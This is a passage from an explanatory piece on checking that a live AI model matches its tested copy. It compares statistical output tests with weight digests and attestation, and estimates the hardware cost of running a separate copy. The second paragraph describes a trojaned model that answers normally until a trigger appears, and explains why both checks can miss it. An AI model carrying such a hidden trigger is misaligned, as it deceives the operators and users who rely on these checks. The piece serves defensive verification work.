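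A statistical test measures what users receive, so it can detect some problems that attestation misses, such as the effects of load, a faulty router or a compiler bug. But it doesn't identify the cause. When Dittmar and colleagues gave Apple's live model a standard knowledge test, it scored lower than Apple had reported for the same style of prompting. They suggest four possible reasons, including a different version of the questions, different settings and a slightly different model, but we can't tell from the scores alone which is right.

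The test can also miss a difference that appears only on unusual prompts. A model with a trojan answers normally until the trigger appears, so thousands of ordinary prompts may not expose it. Comparing digests reveals the change immediately if someone has altered only the live model's weights. Neither method detects a trojan that was there before the team made the copy, because the copy has it too and the digests match.

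It makes sense for a company that controls both systems to check the files with digests and the whole service with a smaller statistical test. If the digests match but the systems' answers still differ, engineers can concentrate on load, stored state and hardware.

### The price of a second machine

Separate hardware is relatively cheap for a service as large as Meta's, where isolated ranking tiers need less than 1% extra capacity. A small team can limit the cost by renting hardware only while it tests. For example, a team with two live GPUs could rent a third for one week in each 13-week quarter. At the same weekly price per GPU, this would add about 3.8% to its hardware bill.

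Sharing would use less capacity. If the copy ran on one of the two live GPUs and made every live request there take 30% longer, that GPU would handle about 77% as many requests. The team would lose 23% of one GPU's capacity during the test week instead of paying for a whole extra GPU. This would save about three-quarters of a small bill, but a single outage caused by the test could easily cost more.

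A separate copy is harder to justify for very large models. If the weights need eight GPUs, the copy also needs eight, even if it receives only one request a minute. An exact clone could avoid this by using the live system's weights in memory, but it would then share any damaged weights, and the team would again be testing the live server itself.

Apple hasn't published how much attestation adds to the cost of its service. Modelstamp's timings suggest that the hashing takes little time. The larger burden is probably the engineering needed to control every program and setting on the server, and to update the reference digests whenever one of them changes. A team that retrains its model every night would need new digests each time, and it would have to repeat the copy's tests before those digests could serve as evidence of the new model's behaviour.
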